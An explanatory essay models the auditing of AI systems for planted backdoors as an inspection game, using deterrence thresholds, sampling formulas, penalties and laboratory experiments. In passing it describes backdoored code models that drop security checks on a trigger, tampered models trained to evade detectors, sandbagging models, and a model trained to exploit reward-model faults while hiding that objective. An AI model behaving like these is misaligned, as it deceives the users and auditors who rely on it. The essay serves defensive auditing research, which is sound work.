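# Auditing AI models for planted hidden behaviours as an inspection game

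## The players, their choices and the inspection game

Auditing an AI model for planted hidden behaviours means checking whether someone has trained it to misbehave in circumstances that ordinary use and testing rarely produce. A hidden behaviour is one that a model has learned to show only under certain conditions. If a particular input switches it on, researchers call the behaviour a backdoor and the input its trigger. The planter is the person or organisation that puts hidden behaviours into a model. The auditor examines the model and decides what to do with it. The auditor cannot try every possible input, and the planter knows this, so each has to choose with the other in mind. This kind of contest is an inspection game. The study of inspection games is a branch of game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on one another, and it grew out of arms control in the 1960s.

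### Hidden behaviours, triggers and open weights

Suppose a software contractor uses an AI model to write code for its clients. The code is sound for nearly all of them. The trigger is the name of one client, a payments company. When a request mentions it, the model leaves out a security check, and the planter can later use the gap to get into the company's systems. If the contractor tests the model on standard programming exercises before adopting it, the model will score well because no exercise mentions the payments company.

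Researchers have built code models of this sort. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) credits Hubinger and colleagues with showing in 2024 that a backdoor can make a language model generate vulnerable code. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) explains that a tampered model may perform normally on clean inputs but return defective or unsafe code when the trigger appears. A trigger can be a sentence structure or writing style as well as a single word, which enlarges the space that an auditor would have to search. *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (2026), a study of models that write chip designs, accordingly assumes a defender who knows nothing about the trigger and can only send the model queries.

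If a model is open-weight, anyone can download its trained parameters (the weights), run it and alter it. An auditor can therefore examine its inner workings and retrain it without asking the developer, but more people can also plant hidden behaviours in it. Sahabandu, Rajabi and colleagues (2022), in *Game of Trojans*, start from the fact that people download models, retrain them and redistribute them. The planter may therefore be the original developer, a supplier of training data, or somebody who later altered a copy.

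### What makes it an inspection game

*Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) defines an inspection game as a mathematical model in which an inspector verifies that another party, the inspectee, keeps to agreed or legal rules. The inspectee has something to gain from breaking the rules and tries to conceal any violation. The inspector has too few resources to check everything and cannot observe a violation directly. Ticket checks on trains and customs controls at airports are examples.

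Planted behaviours fit the inspection game fairly well. The planter wants something (access, money, an advantage over a rival), an audit takes time and computing, and a backdoor gives no outward sign until someone supplies the trigger. The fit is looser in that a state under inspection has usually signed a treaty, while the uploader of a free model may have signed nothing. The mathematics requires only that the planter lose something when an auditor finds the behaviour, but this may not be true of an anonymous uploader.

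Avenhaus and Krieger distinguish inspection games from quality control, where no adversary acts strategically. A tester who opens one crate of light bulbs in ten learns something about the other nine, because the faults don't depend on which crates the tester opens. AI models also have faults that nobody planted. *Securing Code Understanding* is about natural backdoors, weaknesses that arise in normally trained code models even though nobody has tampered with the data. An auditor could estimate how common these are from any fair sample. But a planter who has read the auditor's usual list of test domains will put the backdoor somewhere else, so clean results on that list are no evidence that the backdoor is absent.

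### From test bans to nuclear safeguards

Dresher (1962) wrote *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* for the American research organisation RAND during the Cold War. Avenhaus and Krieger regard this memorandum as probably the first genuine inspection game in the open literature. Dresher asked how an inspector should distribute a fixed number of inspections over a longer series of items or events, such as products leaving an assembly line under a limit on arms production, or earth tremors under a ban on nuclear tests. Dresher also considered that the inspected side might tamper with the pool from which the inspector samples to make detection less likely, which is similar to a planter adding decoys to a model.

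Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*, dropped the assumption that one side's loss is always the other side's gain. When an inspector catches a violation, both sides may be worse off than if the inspectee had obeyed, because the inspectee pays a penalty and the inspection regime has failed to prevent the offence. Maschler also used the fact that the inspector can announce in advance how it will choose its inspections, while the inspectee, who has promised to obey, cannot openly threaten to break the promise. A planter similarly cannot announce a backdoor, because nobody would then adopt the model.

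Avenhaus and Krieger, drawing on the 1996 survey *Inspection games in arms control*, distinguish three phases in the work that followed. From about 1961 to 1968, analysts modelled a nuclear test ban. The Non-Proliferation Treaty then led them to study accounting for nuclear material, and they had to include measurement error in their games. Since 1985 they have responded to treaties on intermediate-range missiles, conventional forces in Europe and chemical weapons, and to perceived failures of verification in Iraq and North Korea.

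The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear facilities under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. One stated aim of its agreements is to deter states from diverting material "by the risk of early detection". The agency judges how quickly it must detect a diversion by the conversion time, which is the time needed to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb. This ranges from seven days for metallic plutonium to one year for low-enriched uranium. Someone who plants a backdoor in a model faces no such delay and can use it from the day a customer puts the model to work, so the audit before adoption matters most.

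### Mixed strategies, equilibrium and leadership

Ferguson and Melolidakis, in *On the Inspection Game*, retell Dresher's game as a contest between a customs inspector and a smuggler. Its smallest version, with two nights and one inspection, shows why inspectors randomise. The smuggler may cross on one of the nights, and gains 1 if the inspector is absent or loses 1 if the inspector is there. On the second night, the smuggler knows whether the inspector has already inspected. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) gives the solution for these payoffs, in which the inspector comes on the first night with probability one third and otherwise waits for the second.

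If the inspector comes on the first night with probability 1/3, a smuggler who crosses that night succeeds two times in three and fails one time in three, for an average gain of 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. Waiting has the same average gain, because one time in three the inspector has already been and the smuggler can cross safely on the second night, gaining 1. Otherwise the smuggler stays at home and gets 0. With any other probability, one plan would be better and the smuggler would choose it. For example, if the inspector always came on the first night, the smuggler would wait and cross safely on the second.

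A mixed strategy is a rule that picks among actions with set probabilities. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies, mixed or not, in which no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. In the equilibrium of the two-night game, the smuggler also uses a mixed strategy, crossing on the first night with probability one third.

Under Stackelberg leadership, one player, the leader, commits to a strategy, and the other, the follower, learns it before responding. In an inspection, the leader announces the odds and leaves each decision to something like a roulette wheel, as von Stengel puts it, so the follower knows the odds but not the outcome. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, hold that leadership applies naturally to inspections. Here, inspector leadership means the auditor commits to an audit policy and announces it before the planter chooses.

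Commitment can halve the inspector's expected loss. Suppose the inspector loses 1 from an undetected crossing and 1/2 from one that is caught. Von Stengel's general solution then gives an expected loss of 2/3 when both sides choose simultaneously and 1/3 when the inspector commits to announced odds. The inspection odds are the same in both cases, but the smuggler responds differently. When both sides choose simultaneously, the smuggler crosses on the first night with probability 2/3. When the inspector commits, the smuggler stays at home as long as the inspection is still to come, because crossing offers no advantage at the announced odds and the inspector could make it strictly worse by raising them slightly. The remaining loss of 1/3 comes from cases where the inspector has used the inspection on the first night.

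The promise is hard to keep because an inspector who expects obedience would rather not inspect, and a follower who suspects this will stop obeying. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) meet the same problem in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, where they train one language model, the solver, alongside another that audits its answers. Heavier penalties discourage the solver from giving persuasive wrong answers, but they also weaken the auditor's incentive to look, since most audits then find nothing and still use resources.

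### Earlier game models of backdoors

*Strategic safeguarding* (Kallas, Le Roux and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which an attacker and a defender choose once each, and the attacker's gain equals the defender's loss. The test case is a small network that reads handwritten digits. In the simplest of three versions, the attacker chooses how strong to make the backdoor's trigger, and the defender chooses how heavily to filter incoming images, although heavy filtering also spoils clean ones. The second version also lets the attacker choose what share of the training images to tamper with, and the third also lets the defender choose what share of inputs to filter. The attacker's score is the rate at which the backdoor works, but it drops to zero if the network's accuracy on clean images falls below 90 per cent, because the defender would then refuse to use the network.

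The strongest attack or defence was not always the best choice. In one run of the simplest version, half of the target digit's training images carried the trigger. The attacker's equilibrium strategy used a very faint trigger about 91 per cent of the time and stronger ones otherwise, and the defender responded with a mix of light and heavy filtering. The backdoor then worked about 11 per cent of the time, close to the rate expected from guessing at random among ten digits. When all of the target digit's training images carried the trigger, the defender's filtering left the network too inaccurate to deploy. These results cover only one backdoor in a very small model. The game does not penalise filtering itself or a failed attack, and the defender never has to decide where to look, which is the auditor's main problem.

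*Game of Trojans* is more discouraging. Sahabandu and colleagues set a tampered image model against a detector designed to distinguish it from a clean model by their outputs on random inputs, with both sides repeatedly adjusting to each other. At the game's solution, the two models' outputs have the same distribution, so the detector gives each model a probability of one half, which is no better than guessing. In experiments on three image datasets, the tampered models evaded the detector as the theory predicts. The attacker in this game knows the detector's statistical parameters and can train against it, and the detector has only one kind of test. An auditor who keeps some tests secret or examines the weights directly is in a better position. Even so, a planter who can train against a test may make it so uninformative that running it in more places doesn't help.

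Agarwal and colleagues' work is the closest to the economics of deterrence and the furthest from backdoors. The misconduct in their game is the solver's own tendency to bluff, not a planted behaviour. With fixed rewards, their basic game typically has a single equilibrium, in which both sides randomise, and ordinary training does not reliably settle there. They therefore let a controller adjust the rewards during training, and report up to 52 per cent fewer hallucinations on programming tasks. The solver is still in training and responds to each new reward, unlike a planter, who has finished before the audit starts.

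The term "auditing game" can mislead here because in AI safety research it usually means a blinded exercise in which one team implants a behaviour and another tries to find it. Such an exercise doesn't require anyone to calculate an equilibrium. *AuditBench* (2026) uses the term in this sense and supplies models that resist disclosing their behaviour when asked, since models that disclose it are trivially easy to catch. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) studied models that deliberately underperform in tests, but it had only ten models and one searching team, too few to estimate detection rates. Still, these exercises are the natural source for the hit rate that an inspection game takes as given.

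### The combined game

None of these works puts several planted behaviours, decoys, a limited audit and a penalty into one game. The game below is new and combines their separate results. Any formula without a named source is derived specifically for this game. The game divides the model's possible behaviour into places, each of which is one unit of auditing work, such as a task domain (payroll software, medical questions) or a class of triggers (company names, dates). *Inspection Games with Local and Global Allocation Bounds* (Deutsch, Golany and colleagues, 2013) had already spread inspections over several sites, in a game between one inspector and one potential violator.

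| Symbol | Meaning | What determines it |
|---|---|---|
| N | Number of places where a behaviour could sit | The model, and how the auditor divides up the work |
| n | Number of places the auditor examines | The auditor's budget |
| h | Hit rate: the chance that auditing a place reveals a behaviour that is there | The auditor's tools and the planter's skill at hiding |
| m | Removal budget: the number of behaviours the auditor can afford to train out | The auditor's budget |
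| r | Number of harmful behaviours; where one would serve, the others are redundancy | The planter |
| d | Number of decoys, harmless oddities that raise alarms and use up effort | The planter |
| G | The planter's gain if the planting goes undetected | What the backdoor is worth |
| L | The planter's loss if the auditor catches it | Law, contracts, reputation |
| p | Detection probability: the chance that the whole audit finds at least one planted behaviour | All the choices above |

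Play runs in this order:

1. The auditor fixes an audit policy and announces it. The policy states how many places the auditor will examine, with what probabilities it will draw them, and what it will do after a find.
2. The planter, knowing the policy, decides whether to plant anything. A planter who goes ahead chooses r, d and the places.
3. The planter releases the model.
4. The auditor draws n places by lot and examines them. Where a behaviour is present, the audit reveals it with probability h and misses it with probability 1 − h. Decoys cause alarms that the auditor has to investigate.
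5. The auditor either refuses the model after a confirmed find (the reject rule) or removes up to m behaviours and then uses it (the repair rule).

The planter sees the policy but not the draw. The auditor sees what turns up in the places it examines. It does not learn r, d or the locations, and it may never know whether anyone planted anything. It can only estimate G and L. The planter may know the hit rate better than the auditor does, because a planter with access to the usual audit tools can try them on the model before releasing it.

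Suppose a behaviour could be planted in any of 100 places, the auditor checks 20 of them at random, and a check in the right place has a hit rate of one half. The auditor then has a 10 per cent chance of detecting a single planted behaviour (20/100 × 1/2). The planter gets 0 by leaving the model alone, G if the planting goes undetected and −L if the auditor catches it. Above a detection probability p*, the deterrence threshold, the planter does better by leaving the model alone. The auditor loses most by missing a harmful behaviour, but it also loses by running audits, raising false alarms and rejecting sound models, so the game, like Maschler's, is not zero-sum.

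The basic game treats all places as alike and assumes that finding or removing one behaviour does not affect the others. It also favours the auditor more than Dresher's game favours the inspector, because the planter has to commit before the first audit, while Dresher's inspectee watches the inspector and can wait until the inspections run out. In the two-night game, the smuggler's advantage comes entirely from watching the inspector. If the smuggler could not watch, the inspector would toss a fair coin to choose which night to inspect, and crossing on either night would bring the smuggler 1/2 − 1/2 = 0 on average. A planter who releases a new version every few months and sees how the auditor treated the last one regains part of that advantage.

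## How much auditing makes planting unprofitable

An audit can deter planting as well as detect it, because a planter who expects to lose by planting a behaviour won't plant one. In the basic game, the chance of detection needed to deter planting depends on the planter's gain, G, and loss, L.

### The deterrence threshold

For an audit with detection probability p, planting pays only if the expected gain exceeds the expected loss:

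(1 − p)G > pL.

Adding pG to both sides turns this into G > p(G + L), so planting stops paying once p rises above

p* = G/(G + L).

Suppose a backdoor is worth 1 to its planter, in millions of dollars or any other unit. If discovery would cost the planter 4 in fines and lost contracts, the threshold detection probability is 1/(1 + 4), or 20 per cent. If discovery would cost only 0.25, the threshold is 1/1.25, or 80 per cent. The planter breaks even at the threshold, so the auditor's detection probability has to be slightly higher to make planting unprofitable. If discovery would cost 4 and the detection probability is 21 per cent, the planter loses 0.05 on average (0.79 × 1 − 0.21 × 4 = −0.05).

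Only the ratio of loss to gain matters:

| Planter's loss, as a multiple of the gain | Deterrence threshold p* |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 0.25 | 80% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 20% |
| 9 | 10% |
| 99 | 1% |

As the penalty grows, the threshold falls quickly at first and then more slowly. A penalty equal to the gain lowers it from 100 per cent to 50, but lowering it from 10 per cent to 5 requires raising the penalty from 9 times the gain to 19 times.

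Preparing a backdoor also takes work. If that work reduces the planter's payoff by C whether or not the auditor finds anything, the threshold drops to (G − C)/(G + L). With G = 1, L = 4 and C = 0.1, the threshold is 18 per cent instead of 20.

Avenhaus and Krieger find that a similar ratio determines whether cheating is profitable when detection is certain but its timing is not. In their game, a yearly inventory at a nuclear store always uncovers a diversion. The operator gains in proportion to the time before detection, then suffers a fixed loss. With one extra inspection on one of three possible dates, the best random schedule limits the expected delay before detection to 11/6 quarters, or five and a half months. The operator then obeys if the loss is more than 11/6 times the gain per quarter. A backdoor whose victims would eventually notice the damage resembles this case more than the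 basic game.

Auditors will rarely know G or L well. Avenhaus and Krieger concede that in many applications analysts can estimate such payoffs only very roughly or not at all, and they recall a dispute at the IAEA over how to avoid the problem. For a single state, assuming values for the gains and losses amounts to choosing an overall detection probability, so the agency could set that probability without mentioning the state's motives. This doesn't work for several states with different incentives, but administrators wanted to do it anyway. The American statistician Carl Bennett remarked that they were "looking for a technical solution of a political problem". An AI auditor who applies one detection probability to everybody faces the same problem. A rate of 21 per cent deters a supplier who would lose four times the gain, but not an uploader who would lose only a quarter of it.

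### From the threshold to a number of places

To turn a detection probability into an amount of work, the auditor needs a sampling formula. Avenhaus and Krieger give one for inspectors who check the seals on casks of spent nuclear fuel. Suppose a store holds N casks, someone has broken r of the seals, and the inspectors check n casks drawn at random. The chance that they find at least one broken seal is

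1 − (1 − n/N) × (1 − n/(N − 1)) × … × (1 − n/(N − r + 1)).

Each broken seal adds a factor to the product, so the chance of finding one rises with the number broken. With a single broken seal, the formula reduces to n/N, so the inspectors need a sample of N times the detection probability they want, rounded up to a whole number.

The formula also applies to planted behaviours, with places instead of casks. With 100 places, one planted behaviour and a hit rate of 1, an auditor reaches the 20 per cent threshold by examining 20 places and the 80 per cent threshold by examining 80. Examining one more place in either case makes planting a losing choice.

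The nuclear case shows roughly how much working time such numbers require. The stores that Avenhaus and Krieger describe hold 80 to 190 casks. Each cask contains 19 fuel elements, and a single element holds about enough plutonium to raise the possibility of a bomb, so even one broken seal is serious. Checking a seal takes about five minutes, and a one-day visit leaves two to three hours for this, enough to check 24 to 36 seals. In a store of 100 casks, the visit therefore has a 24 to 36 per cent chance of detecting a single broken seal. That would deter an operator who stood to lose four times the gain if caught, but it is far too low to deter one who would lose only a quarter of the gain.

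The formula assumes that an inspector who looks at a broken seal will see that it is broken. Auditors of AI models cannot assume this. With a hit rate of h, the detection probability for one planted behaviour is

p = (n/N) × h,

and reaching the threshold takes N × p*/h places. With a hit rate of one half, the 20 per cent threshold takes 40 places instead of 20. The 80 per cent threshold would take 160, but there are only 100.

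An auditor who examines every place once detects a planted behaviour with probability h, the hit rate. If h is below p*, even this full audit doesn't deter planting. A full audit deters only if the loss L is more than (1 − h)/h times the gain G. The loss must exceed the gain if the hit rate is 50 per cent, four times the gain if it is 20 per cent, and nine times the gain if it is 10 per cent. Experimental estimates of h therefore matter as much to deterrence as the auditor's budget.

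Looking again can help if each look has an independent chance of finding the behaviour. With a hit rate of one half, two looks at the same place find it 75 per cent of the time and three looks 87.5 per cent. An auditor could then reach the 80 per cent threshold by examining all 100 places twice and 40 of them, drawn at random, a third time. That takes 240 looks, three times the 80 needed with perfect tools. But the misses may not be independent. If the planter has trained the model to pass a particular test, the auditor's money would be better spent on a different kind of test than on repeating the first.

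An audit that falls short of the threshold still finds a share p of planted behaviours, and the auditor can keep the affected models out of use. But planting remains profitable, so planters will keep trying.

Some places may also be worth more to a planter than others. Deutsch and colleagues calculate the budget an inspector needs when a violator can choose among unequal sites. For each site, they divide the gain from a violation by the penalty for a detected one, where the penalty includes the forfeited gain. The violator obeys everywhere once the inspector's resources exceed the sum of these fractions, provided that no limit on a single site prevents this. Each fraction is the p* of that site, so for N equal places the sum is N × p*. Suppose instead that the planter always loses 4 if discovered, that 10 of the 100 places are worth 4 each, and that the other 90 are worth 0.25 each. The thresholds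 are 1/2 for the valuable places and 1/17 for the rest. The auditor needs 10 × 1/2 + 90 × 1/17, or about 10.3 places, so 11 are enough if the draw favours the valuable ones. Covering every place as heavily as the valuable ones would take 50 places.

Deutsch and colleagues also found that extra resources can leave the inspector worse off in equilibrium when the total is still below the full amount. As the inspector covers the most attractive sites more heavily, the violator starts using another site that the inspector doesn't cover. An auditor with less than the full amount therefore can't assume that each additional test will help.

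### Why a heavier penalty may not reduce planting

The analysis so far assumes a fixed audit rate. An auditor who has not committed to a rate can decide separately for each model, and will audit only if planting seems likely enough to justify the expense. For simplicity, suppose the auditor either examines a whole model or skips it. For a single planted behaviour, fully examining one model in five gives the same 20 per cent chance of detection as examining 20 of the 100 places in every model.

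Let the full audit cost A and find any planted behaviour, and let an undetected behaviour do the auditor harm H, where H is larger than A. The two sides choose without knowing each other's choice:

| | Auditor audits | Auditor does not audit |
|---|---|---|
| Planter plants | Planter −L, auditor −A | Planter G, auditor −H |
| Planter leaves the model alone | Planter 0, auditor −A | Planter 0, auditor 0 |

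No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the planter always planted, the auditor would always audit, making planting unprofitable. If the planter never planted, the auditor would stop auditing to save effort, and planting would become safe. Both sides therefore randomise, as in the smuggling game, each choosing probabilities that leave the other indifferent between its two options.

Suppose the planter puts a backdoor in a model with probability s, and a missed backdoor does harm H. An audit costs A and averts an expected harm of sH, so the auditor is indifferent between auditing and not auditing when s = A/H. The planter is indifferent between planting and not planting when the auditor audits with probability p*. If A is 1, H is 10, G is 1 and L is 4, then in equilibrium the planter puts backdoors in 10 per cent of models and the auditor audits 20 per cent of all models.

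If the planter's loss rises from 4 to 9, the threshold falls to 10 per cent, so the auditor audits half as often. The planter still plants in 10 per cent of models, because A/H has not changed. Tsebelis (1990) argued in *Penalty has no Impact on Crime* that, under a wide range of conditions, a more severe penalty does not change the equilibrium frequency of crime but makes the police enforce the law less often. A government that wants less crime should change the payoffs of the police instead. In the planting game, this would mean making audits cheaper or making the auditor bear more of the harm from a missed backdoor. Halving the cost of an audit halves the planting rate to 5 per cent.

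Better tools lower the planting rate for the same reason. An audit with hit rate h averts only h × H on average when there is something to find, so the planting rate becomes A/(hH). If the hit rate is one half instead of 1, the planting rate doubles from 10 to 20 per cent.

At equilibrium, skipping an audit brings the auditor an expected loss of 0.1 × 10 = 1 per model, the same as the cost of an audit. The auditor is therefore no better off than if it had audited every model, and some backdoors still get through.

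Tsebelis's result depends on the penalty affecting only the offender's payoff. *Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?* (2016), a paper on tax evasion, calls the result misleading because the two sides' payoffs are not independent. The evader's fine is income for the inspecting authority. If a planter had to pay the auditor damages of 10 whenever an audit found the planted behaviour, each successful audit would be worth 20 to the auditor instead of 10, and the planting rate would fall from 10 to 5 per cent. *Does Punishment Matter?* rebuilds the game using findings from studies mainly in the United Kingdom. In that version, severity may affect offending, though less reliably than prevention schemes that reward people for obeying the law.

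### Announcing the audit rate

The auditor can escape the bad equilibrium by committing to an audit rate and announcing it. If it announces 21 per cent when the threshold is 20, planting has an expected value of −0.05, so the planter does not plant. The auditor pays for an average of 0.21 audits per model and suffers no harm, which reduces its expected loss from 1 to 0.21. The audit rate is almost the same as in the equilibrium without commitment, but planting drops from 10 per cent of models to none. Von Stengel found the same pattern for a smuggler, who obeys while the announced inspections remain.

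A heavier penalty is useful again when the auditor commits to an audit rate in advance. If the planter's loss from being caught rises from 4 to 9, the auditor can announce an audit rate of 11 per cent instead of 21 and still deter planting. As in Tsebelis's game, the heavier penalty leads to fewer audits, but here no planting occurs.

A budget fixed in advance removes much of the temptation to skip audits once the announcement has worked. Avenhaus and Krieger leave the cost of inspections out of the inspector's payoff because the IAEA's budget is set by international agreement and the inspector doesn't choose the number of inspections. Obedience can then be an equilibrium even without an announcement, since the inspector gains nothing by skipping inspections. The same holds in Deutsch and colleagues' game, where the inspector has a fixed amount of resources and no other use for them. An AI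 developer or a public body could do the same by paying for a set number of audits before any model arrives, with no refund for audits not carried out.

Avenhaus and Krieger point out that in such a game, the random schedule that serves the inspector best against a violator is also one of the schedules that sustain obedience, where the payoffs allow obedience at all. The inspector can use this schedule without first finding out whether the payoffs allow obedience. Auditors who cannot estimate G and L can therefore still decide how to spread a given budget, although they won't know whether it is large enough to deter planting.

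An auditor's reputation might also replace a formal promise. Andreozzi (2010), in *Inspection games with long-run inspectors*, studies a single long-term inspector facing a population of potential criminals with short horizons and limited ability to calculate. An auditor that has examined models at a steady rate for years is in a similar position, since planters can judge it by its record.

Andreozzi has also objected that when the inspector leads, a stronger incentive to enforce the law can increase violations, the opposite of what Tsebelis's advice suggests. This can happen, for example, if the auditor receives a bounty B for every planted behaviour it finds. If it announces a rate just above p*, nobody plants and it never collects the bounty. If it announces a rate just below p*, the planter always plants, and the auditor collects B in a share p* of cases and suffers H in the rest. The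 auditor does better with the lower rate if p*B > (1 − p*)H, which simplifies to B > H × L/G.

With harm of 10 and a planter's loss of 4, only a bounty above 40 would tempt the auditor to do this. With a planter's loss of 0.25, any bounty above 2.5 would. If the auditor could not commit to an audit rate, the same bounty would reduce planting, because it makes each audit more worthwhile. A developer who hires auditors that set and publish their own audit rates should therefore be careful about paying them for each planted behaviour they find, especially where planters have little to lose.

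### What people did in laboratory games

Real planters and auditors may not behave as these games predict, because few people calculate mixed equilibria before they break a rule. Experimenters have tested the same games with paid volunteers. In *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, Rauhut (2009) divided 196 subjects into inspectees, who could steal money from one another, and inspectors, who could pay to catch them. *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) gives the full design.

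The subjects, at the University of Leipzig, first earned money in a quiz, so that any theft would take something the victim had worked for. Each subject then kept one role for 30 rounds. In every round, a computer formed new groups of two inspectees and two inspectors, and assigned one inspector to each inspectee. A thief gained 5 points and the victim lost 10. An inspector lost 5 points for each inspection and earned 10 if it uncovered a theft. The punishment was 6 points in half of the rounds and 25 in the other half. Some sessions began with the low punishment and others with the high one, so that practice would not distort the comparison.

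A caught thief kept the 5 stolen points but lost 6 under low punishment or 25 under high punishment, for a net loss of 1 or 20. The deterrence threshold is therefore 5/6 (83 per cent) under low punishment and 5/25 (20 per cent) under high punishment, close to the two cases worked out above. In equilibrium, inspectors inspect at the threshold rate and inspectees steal half of the time under either punishment.

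The higher punishment reduced inspections, as Tsebelis's argument implies, but by less than the theory predicts. It also reduced theft, which should not have changed under the theory. When punishment was high, inspectors inspected more than predicted and inspectees accordingly stole less. When it was low, inspectors inspected less than predicted and inspectees stole more. Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment deters because people are imperfect strategists. Rauhut's analysis of play across rounds also found that people learn slowly in such games.

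*Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (Rauhut, 2015) tested the other half of the theory with 200 subjects. In equilibrium, paying inspectors more should reduce theft without changing the number of inspections. Theft did fall, but the inspectors also inspected more. In both experiments, people responded to the other side's incentives, as the theory predicts, but also to their own, which should make no difference in equilibrium.

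These results are mildly encouraging for auditors. A heavier penalty for planting probably deters it somewhat even if nobody has committed to an audit rate, and cheaper audits probably lead to more auditing as well as less planting. When punishment was low, however, inspectors failed to reach the 83 per cent inspection rate needed to make theft unprofitable, and theft was above the predicted 50 per cent. An auditor most needs a high audit rate against planters with little to lose, but may not maintain one if left to its own judgement.

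*Discretionary Sanctions and Rewards in the Repeated Inspection Game* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2016) compared penalties with bonuses in an experiment where subjects played employers and employees over repeated rounds. In each round, the employee chose whether to work, which cost 15 points, or to shirk. At the same time, the employer chose whether to pay 15 points to inspect. An employee caught shirking lost a wage of 20 points. In the equilibrium of a single round, inspection and shirking each occur 75 per cent of the time. In the basic version of the experiment, employers inspected 70 per cent of the time, but employees shirked only about 46 per cent of the time.

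The experimenters then let some employers add a fine or bonus of their own after an inspection. An employer could spend up to 5 points, and each point took 3 from the employee or gave the employee 3. A selfish employer would never spend the points, so in theory the option should have had no effect. Shirking fell to 29 per cent with either fines or bonuses. Fewer inspections were needed with fines, but employers kept all of the resulting gain, whereas with bonuses they shared it with employees. In further sessions, each point spent changed the employee's payoff by only one point, and the results did not differ significantly from those of the basic version.

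Bonuses reduced shirking most, to 15 per cent, when employers could pay them without inspecting. Fines became no more effective than before. Auditors of AI models can't copy this arrangement, because it relied on employers being able to tell from their own earnings whether the employee had worked. A customer who adopts a model with a dormant backdoor sees nothing wrong, and would pay the bonus to the planter too. The version in which a bonus follows an inspection is a closer comparison. For AI models, that bonus could be a higher price for a model that has passed a random audit.

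All of these subjects also played many rounds, so they could see how often inspectors came, which a planter may not be able to do. In the Leipzig and employer games, nobody announced an inspection rate beforehand, so those experiments don't test the commitment that the stronger result depends on.

### Partial inspection and the threat of retaliation

When cargo is screened for nuclear weapons, the inspection rate needed to deter smuggling can depend heavily on the penalty. Haphuriwat, Bier and Willis (2011), in *Deterring the Smuggling of Nuclear Weapons in Container Freight*, examined demands that the United States inspect every container bound for its ports. They used public data to estimate a game between the government and a terrorist group. Inspecting only some containers may be enough if the government can credibly threaten costly retaliation. Otherwise, it will probably have to inspect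 them all.

*Modeling Credible Retaliation Threats in Deterring the Smuggling of Nuclear Weapons* (Shan and Zhuang, 2014) restates the model with its figures. For a single weapon, the condition for deterrence has the same form as the threshold with a planting cost, (G − C)/(G + L). Here G is the damage from a successful attack, which the attacking group counts as its gain, minus its loss from the retaliation that follows. L is its loss from retaliation after a failed attempt, and C is the price of obtaining and smuggling the weapon.

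The best estimates are $3 trillion for the damage and $2.98 trillion for the retaliation after a successful attack, so G is $20 billion. If a weapon costs $1 billion and a failed attempt brings no retaliation, the inspectors need a detection probability of 19/20, or 95 per cent. If a failed attempt also brings retaliation worth $50 billion, they need 19/70, or about 27 per cent. If the group doesn't believe there will be any retaliation, they need 99.97 per cent. Estimates of the chance that inspectors find a weapon when they open the container holding it range from 50 to 100 per cent. At 50 per cent, they would have to open 54 per cent of the containers to reach a detection probability of 27 per cent, and could not reach 95 or 99.97 per cent even by opening all 12 million.

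Haphuriwat and colleagues assumed that the government would carry out its threat. Shan and Zhuang let it reconsider after the attempt. It then retaliates only if the reputation it would lose by doing nothing and the public approval it would win by acting together outweigh the losses from retaliating. Where the threat isn't credible, deterrence takes at least as many inspections as when retaliation is certain. In Shan and Zhuang's calculations for a single weapon with no penalty for a failed attempt, the share that had to be inspected was always 100 per cent once the group disbelieved the threat of retaliation for a successful attack.

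The dollar figures are guesses with very wide ranges, such as $500 billion to $10 trillion around the best estimate of $3 trillion in damage. The 95 per cent result also depends on a small difference between two very large numbers. The distinction between the two penalties is more useful for AI audits. A penalty imposed when the audit finds a backdoor raises the planter's loss, L, while a penalty imposed after investigators trace an attack that used the backdoor lowers the planter's gain, G. Suppose a planter who would gain 1 and lose 0.25 on discovery also expects to pay 0.8 in damages after a successful attack. The net gain falls to 0.2, and the threshold falls from 80 per cent to 0.2/0.45, or about 44 per cent. An audit with a hit rate of one half could then deter the planter, which it could not do before.

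Neither penalty applies to a planter whom nobody can identify, so L is zero and only the cost of making the backdoor brings the threshold below 100 per cent. If making it costs a tenth of what it is worth to the planter, the auditor needs a detection probability above 90 per cent. Sanctions may lower the threshold for suppliers who can be identified, but most audits can only filter out backdoored models from anonymous uploaders, not deter the uploaders from planting them.

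## How often audits find what was planted

Even a full audit can deter planting only if the hit rate, h, is high enough, and only experiments can show how high it is. Several research teams have planted behaviours in models and had other people or programs look for them. The searchers' success rates ranged from zero to 100 per cent.

Most of these rates differ from h. When auditors get a whole model and no hint about where to look, their success rate also depends on whether they look in the right place, so it is closer to the detection probability, p. A hint about where to look brings the rate closer to h.

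### A blind audit by four teams

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), ran a blind test at the AI company Anthropic. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second model that scores answers in place of a human judge. The organisers trained a language model on invented documents describing 52 faults in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these faults. It also exploited the other five, which is evidence that it had learned a general objective of getting high scores from reward models. They also trained it not to disclose this objective. The behaviour had no single trigger, but parts of it appeared only in particular circumstances, such as when a user asked for a recipe.

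Four teams who knew nothing about the training then investigated the model. Some could use sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into features people can interpret.

| Team | Access | Hours of work, all members | Found the objective? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | 1.5 | Yes |
| 2 | Weights and training data | 31 | Yes |
| 3 | Weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | 10 | Yes |
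| 4 | Queries only | More than 70 | No |

The three successful teams all solved the problem by finding the invented documents in the training data. There were roughly 450 of these among about 4.5 million text sequences. Team 1's researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with concerning behaviours, looked at which internal features became active, and found one that led to the documents. Team 3 wrote the openings of the model's answers and let the model continue. Reward models and an Oxford study kept coming up in the continuations, which gave the team words to search for. Marks and colleagues later showed that an ordinary search of the data by meaning could find the same documents, so access to the data probably mattered more than the tools for looking inside the model.

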